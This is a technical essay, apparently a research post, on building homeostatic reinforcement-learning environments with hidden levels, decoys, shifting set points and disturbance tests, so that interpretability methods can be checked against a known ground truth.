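ForageWorld also has useful hidden variables. Food, drink and energy fall by whole points when their timers run out. The agent sees the points, but the timers aren't among its listed inputs. A network might learn to estimate how soon the agent will lose its next point of food, and the experimenter could check that estimate against the timer, which the environment records at every step.

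The same log holds all 512 numbers of the hidden state, the agent's position and levels, and its distance from the nearest cow and predator, but not the precise locations of the lakes. Without these, an experimenter can't easily check whether a supposed thirst signal actually encodes distance from water, so they are among the first things to add.

The published behaviour offers some evidence that agents' needs affect what they do in this world. Food level was among the best predictors of when agents switched between short-, medium- and long-range movement. This is only a correlation, since food level also changes with where the agent has been. Another analysis, of 7,978 choices between food patches, found that agents favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. It didn't include the agent's hunger or thirst at the time, so we can't tell from it whether a thirsty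 agent chooses differently.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a conventional agent, a recurrent network similar to one that does well on Craftax, and trained it with PPO, a common algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Agents did much worse when the network had no memory, or when it had 64 units instead of 512. Removing up to 90% of the weights during training did little harm to performance, so a tester could compare a sparse and a dense network that do about equally well.

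Training takes 3 billion steps, or one to two days on a high-end GPU. Stopping early would produce a different kind of agent. For roughly the first 1.3 billion steps, agents stayed near their starting point for long periods, a strategy that Simmons-Edler and colleagues call "fishing". They then abruptly began to travel farther and trade off food against water.

A smaller map may be a better way to simplify the environment. The designers tried maps of 24 and 48 squares a side before settling on 96. Performance suffered without the extra position-prediction objective on the large map, but not on the small ones. A designer interested in needs could therefore use a small map and drop this objective, which explicitly trains the network to encode position.

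Testing whether a method recovers a set point in ForageWorld would require a new reward. The designer could replace the thresholds with drive reduction and retrain, but nobody appears to have shown that agents learn equally well with that reward.

### A body in three dimensions

*EVAAA* describes the most elaborate body of the six. The agent has to keep satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage within bounds in a 3D world built with the Unity game engine. It receives a first-person camera image, signals for smell, heat and collisions, and a reading of each internal variable. It can move forward, turn left or right, eat or do nothing. Training goes through four stages, from an open field with food and water to a landscape with a patrolling predator and a day-night cycle.

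The reward is described in three different ways. The main definition is drive reduction, the fall in squared distance from the set points between one step and the next. An appendix gives a penalty for the current distance, scaled by how far each variable may safely deviate. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a 2026 press release on the wider project, describes a reward for keeping the variables within viable ranges. These rewards would create different incentives around dying and give different amounts of information about the target. A designer should check the public code to see which one is used before writing an answer key.

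An episode ends when any variable leaves its viable range. The team compared two simpler algorithms, deep Q-learning and PPO, with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its world and uses it to train its policy. DreamerV3 survived longest overall, while the simpler algorithms survived only in the easiest setting. On seven tasks that the agents had not met in training, eight human players succeeded almost every time and far outperformed every agent. Training on harder stages didn't reliably improve the agents' results on these tasks.

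Agents that trained without readings of their internal variables failed completely. This suggests that an agent in this world has to use information about its needs to do well, which is encouraging for a test. In Hayes's foraging task, by contrast, removing the energy gauge after training hardly affected the agents' performance. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent that needs a reading while learning may depend on it less later.

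DreamerV3 is a poor choice for a first test of probes, even though it survives better. Its world model is trained to predict what the agent will sense, including its internal readings, so it will tend to encode hydration whether or not the policy uses it. Finding hydration there with a probe is therefore little evidence that the policy uses it. PPO in the easiest setting avoids this problem and still leaves four variables to study. Probing for body temperature still needs care, because the agent also senses the heat around it, and a signal that tracks one will often track the other.

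EVAAA's test tasks provide some of the situations that an experimenter would otherwise have to build. In one that AlphaGalileo describes, the agent has to choose between resources according to its current needs. In another, it has to weigh a resource against the risk of damage. In a third, the internal variables shift suddenly and the agent has to change its goal. An interpretability researcher could record the network's activations just before and after such a shift, while the surroundings stay nearly the same.

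The set points alone are a poor standard for checking what an interpretability method finds. In one maze task, some agents that couldn't find food ended the episode by letting themselves die. In training, each new episode had put the food in a randomly chosen region, so a restart offered another chance of finding it nearby. A method that detected this tendency would be describing the agent correctly, even though no designer would have listed it as a goal.

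### Matching the environment to the test

The four-resource grid is the best place to start. Its set points are exact, its variables don't affect one another, and its agents learn to regulate them. Training a hundred agents would take 3 million steps in total, a thousandth of a single ForageWorld run. The designer should increase the rate of loss, vary the starting levels and add a fifth resource as a decoy, with a gauge but no reward. If a method can't tell the decoy from the four needs here, there is little point in running a larger test.

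A method that passes could next be tried on Yoshida's task with a second need added, to test whether it works on something the network has to remember. ForageWorld is then the natural test of scale, since its log already pairs the hidden state with the true levels. I would leave EVAAA until last, because its camera images and uncertain reward could spoil a result in several ways unrelated to the method.

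Four Demands suits the narrower purpose of testing claims about how a need changes the agent's choice, because the designer can calculate the best move in every situation. Pihlakas's grids are most useful for checking that a method doesn't detect regulation where there is none.

None of the six environments includes a decoy as published, so a designer has to add one. The table compares them on this and the other properties a test depends on.

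| Environment | Known target | Links between variables | Levels in the input | Changing one level alone | Adding a decoy | Recording activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-resource grid, Dulberg and colleagues | Set point of 5 for each | Independent | All visible | Simple | Fifth resource with a gauge and no reward | Easy, small networks without memory |
| Four Demands, Shuvaev and colleagues | None, needs only grow and reset | Independent | Visible, or hidden in the comparison networks | Simple | Fifth need with no reward | Easy, 300 hidden units |
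| Food and drink grids, Pihlakas | Lower and upper thresholds | Independent | Visible | Simple | Extra gauge left out of the score | Easy, but the agents regulate poorly |
| Three food sources, Yoshida | Set point of 0 | Only one variable | Energy visible, food location hidden | Simple | Second gauge with its own sources | Easy, one recurrent layer |
| ForageWorld, Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Threshold of 5 for each | Food and drink affect health | Levels visible, timers hidden | Possible, but health may follow | New variable in the game code | Built in, at every step |
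| EVAAA, from *EVAAA* | Set points within viable ranges | Apparently independent | All visible | Partly built into one test task | New variable in the Unity code | Harder, especially with DreamerV3 |

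## Designing the internal variables so that a method can be right or wrong

Finding a hydration signal in an agent's network is informative only if the interpretability method could have failed to find one. In most homeostatic environments it could hardly have failed, because hydration is one of the network's inputs and is correlated with several other quantities. A designer can remove many of these easy successes by changing how the internal variables behave and what the agent observes of them. Most of the changes proposed here have precedents, but no published environment appears to combine them.

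### Hiding a level so that the agent has to estimate it

When an agent has a hydration gauge, a probe that finds hydration in its network may only have found a copy of the input. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy can come from the input. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then trained probes to identify the tense of the main verb from the activations. In one design, the probe was right 82% of the time when the network started from ready-made word vectors, which already encode a good deal of grammar. With random starting vectors it was right 61% of the time, so most of the first probe's accuracy above the 50% chance level came from the word vectors.

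In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) compared agents with and without a hunger gauge. Their agent walks through a three-dimensional field, gathers food and avoids poison. Its one internal variable, satiety, runs from 0 to 100 and falls at a constant rate, and the agent dies at 0. They trained networks with and without memory and tested how well satiety predicted each network's value estimate. Satiety did not predict the estimate in networks with neither a gauge nor memory, which had no information about it. It did predict the estimate in recurrent networks without a gauge, so those networks must have inferred satiety from earlier events.

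An estimate of this kind tests a method better than a copied input does. But the same experiment shows that an agent may estimate a level and make little use of it. Agents with the gauge often paused in front of food until they were hungry enough to benefit from all of it, while recurrent agents without the gauge wasted even more food than the memoryless ones. The reward in each frame was the current satiety, so an agent has to track satiety to forecast reward well, whether or not it eats sensibly.

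The simplest way to hide a level is to remove it from the agent's observations, but this can go wrong in two ways. If every episode starts at the same level and every step lowers it by the same amount, the network can count steps and drinks instead of tracking the level itself. If the starting level is random and never observed, the agent has no way to work out the level, and a tester would be marking methods wrong for failing to find it.

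A linear probe can still succeed by reading the input when the gauge is delayed. Suppose the reading is 20 steps old and hydration falls by 0.05 per step. Unless the agent has drunk in the meantime, the reading is exactly 1 too high, and a linear probe corrects a constant offset automatically. The delay only matters if drinks or other irregular changes often happen within those 20 steps.

If a gauge is noisy, the designer can calculate how much memory would improve an estimate of the true level. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, added variables that move by a random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 1, and appear in the input with noise of the same size. A Kalman filter, the standard way to combine noisy readings of a drifting quantity, gives the best possible estimate. Its typical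 error here is 0.79, compared with 1 for the latest reading alone, so a network with a perfect memory would look much like one that copies its input. If the variable moves by only 0.1 a step, the filter's error drops to 0.31 and the two kinds of network are easy to tell apart. The filter's estimate is also the fair target for a method, because no agent could estimate the true level more accurately.

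In some experiments in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), an agent saw its partner's energy level only as five numbers, which a small network with fixed random weights computed from the true value. A designer could disguise the agent's reading of its own energy the same way. But because all five numbers depend on a single level, a weighted sum of them may still come close to it, so the tester should also run the same probe on the raw input for comparison.

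For a first test, occasional readings seem best. The gauge shows the exact level on a few steps and is blank on the rest, with a separate input to mark it as blank. Between readings, the agent has to update the last reading with everything that has happened since. If the agent can see all those changes, it can work out the level exactly, and the answer key needs no filter. The tester should then check whether a method recovers the *change* since the last reading, because a network that only stored the old number would otherwise pass.

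### Decoys

*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of artificial agents with internal states, separates variables that influence control from "passive telemetry". A decoy such as the salt gauge is passive telemetry that looks like a need.

A decoy will probably still leave traces in the network. In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to compare the first letters of two strings made of a's and b's, and inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer units carried less information about the c but did the task just as well. So a method can correctly detect salt in an agent's network, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that salt is a need or that the agent acts on it.

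The closest precedent in reinforcement learning is a maze to which Lambrechts and colleagues added useless variables that wander over time. The agent has to remember a sign from the start of a long corridor. As training went on, the network's hidden state held more information about the maze and less about the useless variables. With four useless variables, it still held more about them than about the maze, because the maze's 102 possible states take at most 6.7 bits to specify, while the wandering variables spread further with every step. A method that ranked variables by the amount of information in the network would have put the useless ones first. The amounts also kept changing long after the agents had found the best policy, so a tester who stops training when the reward levels off may get a network that would have lost more information about the useless variables with further training.

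A fair decoy needs the same range, rate of change and gauge as a real need. Giving it the same rules isn't enough, because if salt falls by 0.05 a step like hydration, an agent with no reason to collect salt will let it fall from 5 to 0 in 100 steps and stay there. The designer could replay hydration levels from another episode as the salt level. This would match the variation exactly, but the agent couldn't influence salt, and a method might tell salt from hydration by that difference alone.

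A better solution is to let every level drift both up and down. The decoy then varies over its whole range, more than the needs do, because the agent holds the needs near their set points. The tester should therefore also make recordings in which a script chooses the agent's moves and treats all the variables alike. The network still receives its usual inputs and updates its hidden state, but it can't control the needs. These recordings depart from normal behaviour, though probably by a tolerable amount. When Lambrechts and colleagues fed their networks histories with random actions, information about the relevant variables still increased over training, even when every action was random, although more randomness meant less information.

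A variable can also be a need for one agent and a decoy for another. In the simplest environment in Yoshida and Man, one agent controls the food and can eat it or pass it to a partner. When the agent could see the partner's energy but its reward depended only on its own energy, it rarely shared. When the reward also included the partner's drive at half weight, it learned to share, especially when the partner's energy was low. The partner's energy isn't a clean decoy in the first version, because the episode ended if either agent went without food for too long. But the gauge is the same in both versions, and only the reward differs. A tester could make a similar comparison by training one group of agents with salt as the decoy and another with hydration as the decoy. If a method labels hydration a need in both groups, it is responding to the gauge or to how hydration changes over time.

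### Moving the set point

If the set point is fixed at 5, the error is always 5 minus the level, so a level of 4.2 always means an error of 0.8. No linear probe can separate the two, because any weighted sum of activations that predicts one also predicts the other after a change of sign and an added constant. Dulberg and colleagues varied the set point only between agents, so level and error cannot be separated this way within any one of their networks.

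The remedy is to change the set point between episodes. Suppose it is 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability, and regulation leaves the level scattered around it by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the set point is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.67, and the noise adds 0.25, so the variance of the level is 2.92. The error is just the noise with its sign reversed, so its variance is 0.25 and its covariance with the level is −0.25. The squared correlation is

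0.25² / (2.92 × 0.25) ≈ 0.09

The level now explains about 9% of the variance in error, down from 100%, so a probe can no longer predict error accurately from the level alone.

But the level now tracks the set point, which explains the other 91% of the level's variance. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated simple control systems and found a stronger version of the same pattern. With a randomly varying set point, the level's correlation was −0.03 with the error and 0.998 with the set point. In the example above, the error and the set point together explain all of the level's variance, however much noise regulation leaves. Tighter regulation therefore makes the level harder to separate from the set point, and looser regulation makes it harder to separate from the error.

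A tester can separate the effects of the level and the set point by starting some episodes at a level independent of the set point and recording before the agent corrects it. The tester can then describe any signal a method reports with two weights, one for the level and one for the set point. A signal for the level has weights of 1 and 0, while a signal for the error (set point minus level) has weights of −1 and 1, so it stays the same when the level and set point rise by the same amount.

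This check works for a single unit or feature. It is less informative for a probe trained to predict error, because the probe can do the subtraction itself. If the network stores the level in one group of units and the set point in another, a linear probe will predict the error accurately even if the network never computes it.

The agent also has to know which set point applies. Otherwise it would do best to aim for a compromise around 5, and its network would contain no error signal for a method to find. The designer can add a light to the input, with a different colour for each set point. Alternatively, the agent could infer the set point if its input includes its latest reward. With squared error as drive, an agent at a level of 5 that drinks one unit receives a reward of 3 if the set point is 7, −1 if it is 5 and −5 if it is 3, so one drink is enough to identify the set point. The network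 would then have to remember the set point, which would suit a later, harder test. The decoy should have a light too, because a missing light would identify it as the decoy.

### Keeping enough variation to measure

An agent that regulates hydration well leaves little variation in it for a probe to predict. Suppose the network stores hydration, and a probe recovers it with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2 at every level. If the standard deviation of hydration itself is σ, the squared correlation between the probe's output and the true level is

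σ² / (σ² + 0.2²)

This is 0.04/0.08, or 0.50, when regulation holds σ at 0.2, and 1/1.04, or 0.96, when disturbances raise σ to 1. The network encodes the variable the same way in both cases. A tester who compared a well-regulated need with a freely drifting decoy could therefore conclude that the network represents the decoy better, even though it represents both equally well.

Medical devices have the same problem, because the body regulates much of what they measure. Ramírez, Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, compared a wristband with clinical equipment in healthy young volunteers. At rest, the correlation was 0.98 for heart rate but only 0.35 for blood oxygen, although the average error was about 2% for both. The paper attributes the low correlation to how little blood oxygen varied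 between the volunteers, with a standard deviation of 1.35 percentage points. *A ratiometric-based measure of gene co-expression* quotes the statisticians Bland and Altman on the general principle that a correlation depends on the population as well as on the variables.

The wristband's small percentage error doesn't show that it worked well, either. Its root-mean-square error for blood oxygen was 2.61 points, whereas reporting the group's average for every volunteer would have given an error of only 1.35. When the range is narrow, then, a readout can be good despite a low correlation or useless despite a low percentage error. Testers should report a probe's error in the variable's own units, next to the error from always guessing the average. They should also widen the range, since no statistic can make up for missing variation.

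Small omissions also matter more when the level stays in a narrow range. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the level was the sum of the controller's output and an outside disturbance, and the experimenter could measure disturbances that made up 90% of the total variance. The sum of the output and the measured disturbances correlated at only 0.13 with the level, because the unmeasured part varied far more than the level did. Kennaway writes that "the better the controller controls, the smaller the correlation". A tester who reconstructs hydration from a log of drinks and losses could fail the same way by leaving out one minor loss, so the environment should log the hydration level itself.

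The designer can widen the range by making levels jump at random. In one world of Yoshida and Man, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that leaves it with too little energy to move. Jumps for testing should be more frequent and go both up and down. They should also happen during training. Otherwise the tester would be studying how the network reacts to levels that were absent from training. An agent trained with jumps also can't rely on a fixed route past the lake, so it has more reason to track its needs.

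Two details are easy to get wrong. If a level is hidden, the agent needs a reading right after each jump, or its estimate will be out of date for lack of information. The reward should also include the change in drive that the jump causes. If the designer leaves it out, the agent receives reward for repairing the damage without having received a penalty when the damage occurred, and the terms in the sum behind Keramati and Gutkin's proof no longer cancel.

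### Other explanations for the same signal

Even a hydration level that is hidden, jumps and is well matched can correlate with another variable, most obviously another need. Dulberg and colleagues started all four levels at the same low value, with the same rate of loss, so all four rise together as the agent learns to feed itself. Suppose energy and hydration share a component with a standard deviation of 1, and each also has a separate component with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their correlation is then 1/1.25, or 0.8, so a perfect readout of energy explains 64% of the variance in hydration. Independent jumps that raise the standard deviation of each separate component to 2 reduce this to 4%.

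Shared resources link needs more closely. In the environment of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, sleep restores both energy and health. Energy can also limit which actions the agent can take, as in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024). An apparent signal for low energy may then actually represent that certain actions are unavailable. For a first test, each variable should have its own source and no effect on the others. The sources should move between episodes so that thirst doesn't always coincide with being far from a particular corner.

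An internal clock is harder to rule out. If hydration falls at a steady rate and the agent drinks at regular intervals, time since the last drink predicts hydration perfectly, and recurrent networks readily learn to keep time. In *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Labash, Stelzer and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect food by day and be home by night. Each day lasted 40 steps. The agent could see whether it was light but not how soon darkness would fall, and it needed at least four steps to get home. After training, they fixed the light at permanent day or night. The network's activity kept cycling with a period of roughly 40 steps, and the agent kept leaving the food area on schedule.

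If drift changes direction at random, elapsed time no longer determines the level. Suppose a level moves up or down by 0.1 at each step, with a 5% chance that the direction flips. After 20 steps the level has typically moved by about 1.5, but the direction can't be worked out from the time alone. The agent can still track the level if it observes the direction. Episodes should vary in length too. Labash and colleagues trained an agent on four-day episodes and tested it on eight-day ones. From the fifth day the agent left home a few steps late, probably because training episodes had always ended after day four.

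The network may also track whatever disturbs the level instead of the level itself. In Kennaway's simplest simulation, a controller keeps adjusting its output until the level matches a fixed set point. It senses only the difference between the two. Its output, the only number it stores, had a correlation of −0.999 with the outside disturbance and 0.002 with the level. A researcher who found a record of the disturbance in this controller would be right, because the output has to cancel the disturbance. A trained agent could arrive at a similar solution, so the answer key should list the disturbance among the correct findings.

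Drive is easily mistaken for error when the recordings contain only deficits. If there is one need, its drive is the squared error, and the error is spread evenly between 0 and 4, the correlation between error and drive is 0.97, so a unit that tracks drive looks like one that tracks error. If the error is spread evenly from −4 to 4, the correlation is zero, because a surplus of 2 and a deficit of 2 produce the same drive. This is another reason to include jumps in both directions. Having several needs also helps, because each then accounts for only part of the total drive.

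Every agent trained with a value estimate must represent value in some form. For memoryless agents with a gauge, Sokoloski and colleagues could predict about three quarters of the variation in value estimates from satiety and the time until the next meal. A unit that encodes value will therefore respond to hunger without being a hunger signal. The direction of the response depends on the reward. Their reward was satiety itself, so value rose with satiety, but if the reward is drive reduction, a hungry agent next to food expects more reward than a full one. The tester can separate hunger from value by varying the distance to food independently of hunger, and by checking whether a supposed hunger unit still responds to hunger when the value estimate stays the same.

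### A minimal specification

The world in the table is a small grid with a reward for reducing drive, as in Dulberg and colleagues' world, but most of its other settings differ. It has three internal variables, A, B and C. For each agent, two are needs and one is a decoy.

| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Grid | 5 by 5 squares, with one station for each variable on a different random square in every episode |
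| Actions | Move in four directions, wait, add, remove. At a station, add and remove change the matching level by 0.5. Elsewhere they do nothing |
| Levels | From 0 to 10, with a random starting value for each variable |
| Drift | 0.1 a step for each variable, up or down, with a 5% chance per step that the direction flips |
| Jumps | For each variable, a 0.5% chance per step of a new random level between 0 and 10 |
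| Set points | 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability, separately for each variable and episode |
| Gauges | The exact level on the first step, right after a jump and on a random 2% of other steps. Otherwise blank, with a flag |
| Other inputs | Positions of the agent and stations, last action, direction of each variable's latest drift, a set-point light for each variable |
| Reward | The fall in the summed squared errors of the two needs, including the effect of jumps |
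| Discount factor | 0.97 |
| Episode length | Random, between 800 and 1,200 steps. No level ends an episode |
| Network | One recurrent layer of 128 units with outputs for policy and value, trained with PPO |
| Agents | 30, with each variable as the decoy in 10 of them |

At each step, the environment applies the action, then the drift, then the limits of 0 and 10, then any jump. It then calculates the reward and sends the new inputs. This order means the agent can always work out its exact levels from the last readings and what has happened since. At every step, the environment should log the three levels, set points and drift directions, any jumps, the time since each reading, the value estimate and all 128 activations.

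Testers need two sets of recordings, both made with learning switched off. The first shows the agent's normal behaviour as it acts freely in ordinary episodes. The second allows a fair comparison between variables. A script chooses the moves, visiting the three stations equally often and adding or removing at random, so that the needs and the decoy have the same spread. Each scripted episode lasts 30 steps, has no jumps and shows the gauges only on the first step. Testers analyse the last 20 steps.

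When the drive is a sum of squares, the needs don't interact in the reward. Once a method works in this case, the designer can switch to a drive that takes a root of the sum and test whether the method detects the interaction.

Nobody appears to have trained agents on exactly this world, so the numbers are starting points. The biggest risk is that the agents won't learn to regulate at all when the gauges are blank most of the time. Training a few agents with the gauges always on would be a sensible first step. If those agents regulate and the others don't, the designer can show readings more often, though the network will then have less to remember.

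## Checking that the trained agent regulates what it was rewarded for

An agent may hold one need steady and neglect the others, even when the reward weights them equally. This happened when Metoyer trained agents in DoorKey, a small puzzle world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned a reward for reaching the goal and a drive-reduction reward for three needs that grew with every step. New views relieved one need, picking something up relieved another, and opening or closing the door relieved the third. When the needs grew quickly, most agents ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. In the nine such agents with the fastest-growing needs, the need to pick things up averaged between 0.10 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two needs stayed at 0.90 or higher.

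The answer key for these agents should list one regulated need, not three. An agent can also regulate something that only correlates with a need, such as the time since its last drink. The tester has to determine from the agent's behaviour what it regulates before examining its network.

### The test for the controlled variable

Psychologists have a procedure for finding out which variable an organism controls, called the test for the controlled variable. It comes from William Powers's perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms behave so as to keep their perceptions at values they set themselves. *Taking Purpose into Account in Experimental Psychology* (Marken, 2013) gives the steps. The tester guesses which variable the organism controls, predicts how various disturbances would change it if nothing opposed them, then applies the disturbances and measures the actual change. If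 the change is close to the prediction, the organism isn't controlling that variable, and the tester tries another guess. If none of the disturbances has its predicted effect, the guess was right.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, reported a version with decoys. A person watched four bars of light on a screen, each pushed up and down by its own random disturbance. A single control stick moved all four bars, two in one direction and two in the other. Powers asked the person to choose one bar and hold it still. The person saw and affected every bar, but only the chosen one stayed in place.

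To identify that bar from the recordings, Powers calculated how much each bar would vary if the stick's movements were unrelated to its disturbance, and compared this with how much it actually varied. On Powers's scale, 0 means no control and a negative score means the person's behaviour steadies the bar. A controlled bar typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. Powers then covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, and the person stopped controlling it. Covering the other bars made no difference.

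The disturbances are essential because models with and without control can fit undisturbed behaviour equally well. Marken asked a person to move a cursor to an upper target when it turned blue and to a lower one when it turned yellow. A model in which the colour triggers a movement and a model in which the person controls the cursor's position each explained 91% of the variance in the person's mouse movements. When Marken added a hidden disturbance to the cursor, the trigger model explained only 47% and the control model 87%. Similarly, if a homeostatic agent may be following a fixed route, a recording of its undisturbed behaviour can't show whether it is regulating anything. *Living Control Systems* (2025), a paper on honeybees, makes the general point that researchers can identify a controlled variable only by disturbing it.

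### Measuring how strongly an agent regulates

Marken (2014), in *Nature of Control*, gives a simple formula for the strength of control:

stability = expected variation / observed variation

A stability of 1 means no control, and higher values mean stronger control. Testers can measure stability without knowing the set point. Marken's example is a person who deliberately keeps a cursor an inch to the right of its target. The average distance from the target is large, which looks like poor control, but stability is high. Similarly, an agent that holds hydration firmly at 4 when its set point is 5 regulates hydration well, but at the wrong level. Testers should report both stability and average error.

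The difficult part is deciding what variation to expect. Marken uses the variation that would have occurred if the person had done nothing. In a grid world, however, an agent with no interest in salt may still pick some up on its way to the water. This adds to the observed variation and pushes stability below 1. Powers's calculation avoids the problem by including the variation that comes from the person's own actions. If o is the agent's contribution to a level and d is the disturbance, the variance of the level is

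Var(o + d) = Var(o) + Var(d) + 2 Cov(o, d)

Powers's expected variance is the sum of the first two terms. The observed variance is smaller only if the covariance is negative, which means that the agent's actions tend to oppose the disturbance.

A test of whether the agent regulates hydration should measure its hydration level rather than count its drinks. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots Part 4*, treats behaviour as a consequence of an organism's output rather than the output itself. An agent that keeps hydration at 5 has to drink more when hydration falls faster, so the number of drinks changes even though the level it maintains stays the same.

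### A worked example

A tester can run the same moment several times with a simulated agent, which allows a stricter test than Powers could give a person. The procedure proposed here is for the three-variable world from the previous section, where hydration and energy are the needs and salt is the decoy.

The tester turns off learning and the random jumps, saves the state of an episode, and runs three copies of it for 30 steps with the same random drift. The untouched copy continues as before. In the free copy, the tester shifts one level by 2 and lets the agent respond. In the replay copy, the tester makes the same shift but forces the agent to repeat its moves from the untouched copy. In all three copies, the agent gets a gauge reading at the moment of the shift, as it did with the jumps in training.

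The predicted effect is the difference between the replay and untouched copies, since the agent makes the same moves in both. The actual effect is the difference between the free and untouched copies. Thirty steps are enough, because the agent needs at most eight moves to reach a station and four more actions to correct a shift of 2.

The table shows made-up results for one agent after four shifts of each variable. No level reaches its limits, so the replay copy always predicts a remaining gap of 2.

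| Shift | Gap left in hydration | Gap left in energy | Gap left in salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +0.5 | +2 | +2 |
| −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| +2 | 0 | +2 | +2.5 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Expected mean square | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Observed mean square | 0.19 | 2.06 | 4.56 |
| Stability | 21 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The agent regulates hydration but not salt. The salt gap stays close to 2, as predicted, and grows once because the agent happened to add some salt. The agent corrects an energy deficit but not a surplus, since energy has a stability of 32 after a decrease and 1 after an increase. A tester who calculated only the overall figure of 1.9 would think energy was weakly regulated. An interpretability method that found a signal for energy deficit but none for surplus would be right about this agent, although the reward penalizes both.

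The replay copy also lets the tester identify cases where the world restores a level by itself. For example, when an agent follows a fixed loop past a lake, the replay copy recovers as well as the free one, so the tester expects no gap and doesn't credit the agent with regulating the level. The same applies when levels reach their limits. If salt reaches 10 in every copy, the gap closes without any help from the agent.

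The length of the test should suit the environment. In Dulberg's grid, the agent can't get rid of food, and a surplus of 2 takes 500 steps to wear off at 0.004 a step. Every agent there would fail a 30-step test of whether it corrects surpluses.

### Ruling out a proxy

Hydration may pass this test only because the agent regulates something closely related to it. Marken describes this problem in research on how people catch a ball. One hypothesis was that people run so that the ball's path looks straight to them. With an ordinary ball, it is hard to tell whether they are controlling the path's straightness or something else that keeps it straight. So researchers threw Frisbees, which fly irregularly. People caught them even though the paths looked bent, which ruled out the hypothesis. Several other candidates for the controlled variable remained, including the vertical speed of the object's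 image.

To rule out a proxy in a homeostatic agent, the tester needs a disturbance that separates the proxy from the need. Suppose hydration falls by 0.05 a step and the agent goes to drink every 40 steps, when hydration has dropped from 5 to 3. It could be responding to the hydration level or to the elapsed time. If the tester doubles the rate of loss, an agent that responds to the level will go after 20 steps, while one that responds to elapsed time will still go after 40, when hydration is down to 1.

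A false gauge reading can show whether the agent regulates the true level or the reading. If the tester makes hydration read 2 too low, an agent that relies on the gauge will drink until the true level is 2 too high. An agent with a memory may partly discount a reading that conflicts with what it remembers. Either result helps the tester decide whether the answer key should list "hydration", "the hydration gauge" or "estimated hydration". Blanking the gauge is equivalent to using Powers's cardboard strip, but a recurrent agent may keep regulating from memory for a while.

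Some proxies combine several variables. In another of Powers's experiments, people held the difference between two bars constant while both bars drifted up and down together. A test of either bar alone would have missed this. An agent might regulate the total of energy and hydration. If the tester lowers energy by 2, such an agent could restore the total by adding 1 to each. Energy would then be 1 too low, giving it a stability of 4, and hydration would be 1 too high even though the tester had not disturbed it. After each shift, the tester should record every level and check simple sums and differences.

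No finite set of disturbances can rule out every possible proxy, so the answer key should list the proxies that the test excluded. Anyone who proposes another can then design a disturbance to test for it.

### Agents that can reset their needs

Metoyer's main experiment shows how misleading a low drive can be. The experiment included an action that set all three needs to zero at once, with no penalty. With this action available, only 2 of 80 DoorKey agents learned to solve the puzzle, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second puzzle, 0 of 20 agents learned the solution with the action available, compared with 20 of 20 without it.

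Agents that failed this way earned less reward than they could have. By the telescoping sum, the needs could contribute at most 0.75 to an agent's return, and the trained agents earned between 0.69 and 0.72 in total. On each of 200 layouts, Metoyer found a way to earn at least 1.46 by resetting the needs once or twice and then solving the puzzle. A tester who used the best policy as the ground truth for what the agents had learned would therefore have been wrong about nearly every agent.

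The needs looked very well regulated. Drive averaged between 0.02 and 0.04, down from 0.75 at the start of an episode. Yet the agents' choices were close to random. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the typical agent, out of a maximum of 1.95 for seven actions.

Random behaviour is enough to keep drive low in this world. An agent that chooses uniformly at random among seven actions resets its needs every seven steps on average. If a tester raised all its needs to the maximum, the agent would have a 95% chance of resetting them within 20 steps. It would pass any test that checks only for recovery, even though its actions don't depend on its needs. The replay copy would recover just as well, so this behaviour would not count as regulation under the stricter test.

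The trained agents weren't purely random. They used the reset on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19% to 27% when needs grew four times as fast. These figures pool all the steps in the last tenth of training, so they don't show whether an agent was more likely to reset its needs when they were high. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the agents failed because a nearly random policy already collects most of the available need reward, and the frequent relief drowns out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

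Penalizing use of the reset brought the puzzle-solving back. In the one setting that Metoyer tested, 1 of 20 agents solved DoorKey with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 per use, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Seven of those last 20 still used the reset at least once per episode, and they learned more slowly than agents without a reset. For a test of interpretability methods, leaving the reset out is simpler, since a penalty adds another term to the reward and the answer key. A designer should also look for other features that act as resets, such as the rooms in Shuvaev's grid, which drop a need to zero whatever its size.

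Agents like these make poor positive examples because the policy may have learned little beyond how often to press a button, even though low needs suggest that the network must be tracking them. They are useful as negative controls if the tester has established that their actions don't depend on their needs.

### What a clamp can test

Clamping a level can show how the agent regulates the other levels, but not whether it regulates the clamped one, because its actions can't change that level. Dulberg and colleagues clamped one level at step 15,000 in 50 single-network agents and 50 modular agents. The clamp disrupted the single-network agents' control of the other three levels, but not the modular agents'.

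No agent had experienced the clamped level of 20 before, so the experiment tests together whether the agent regulates its needs and whether it still does so in unfamiliar conditions. Testing an interpretability method mainly requires knowing the first.

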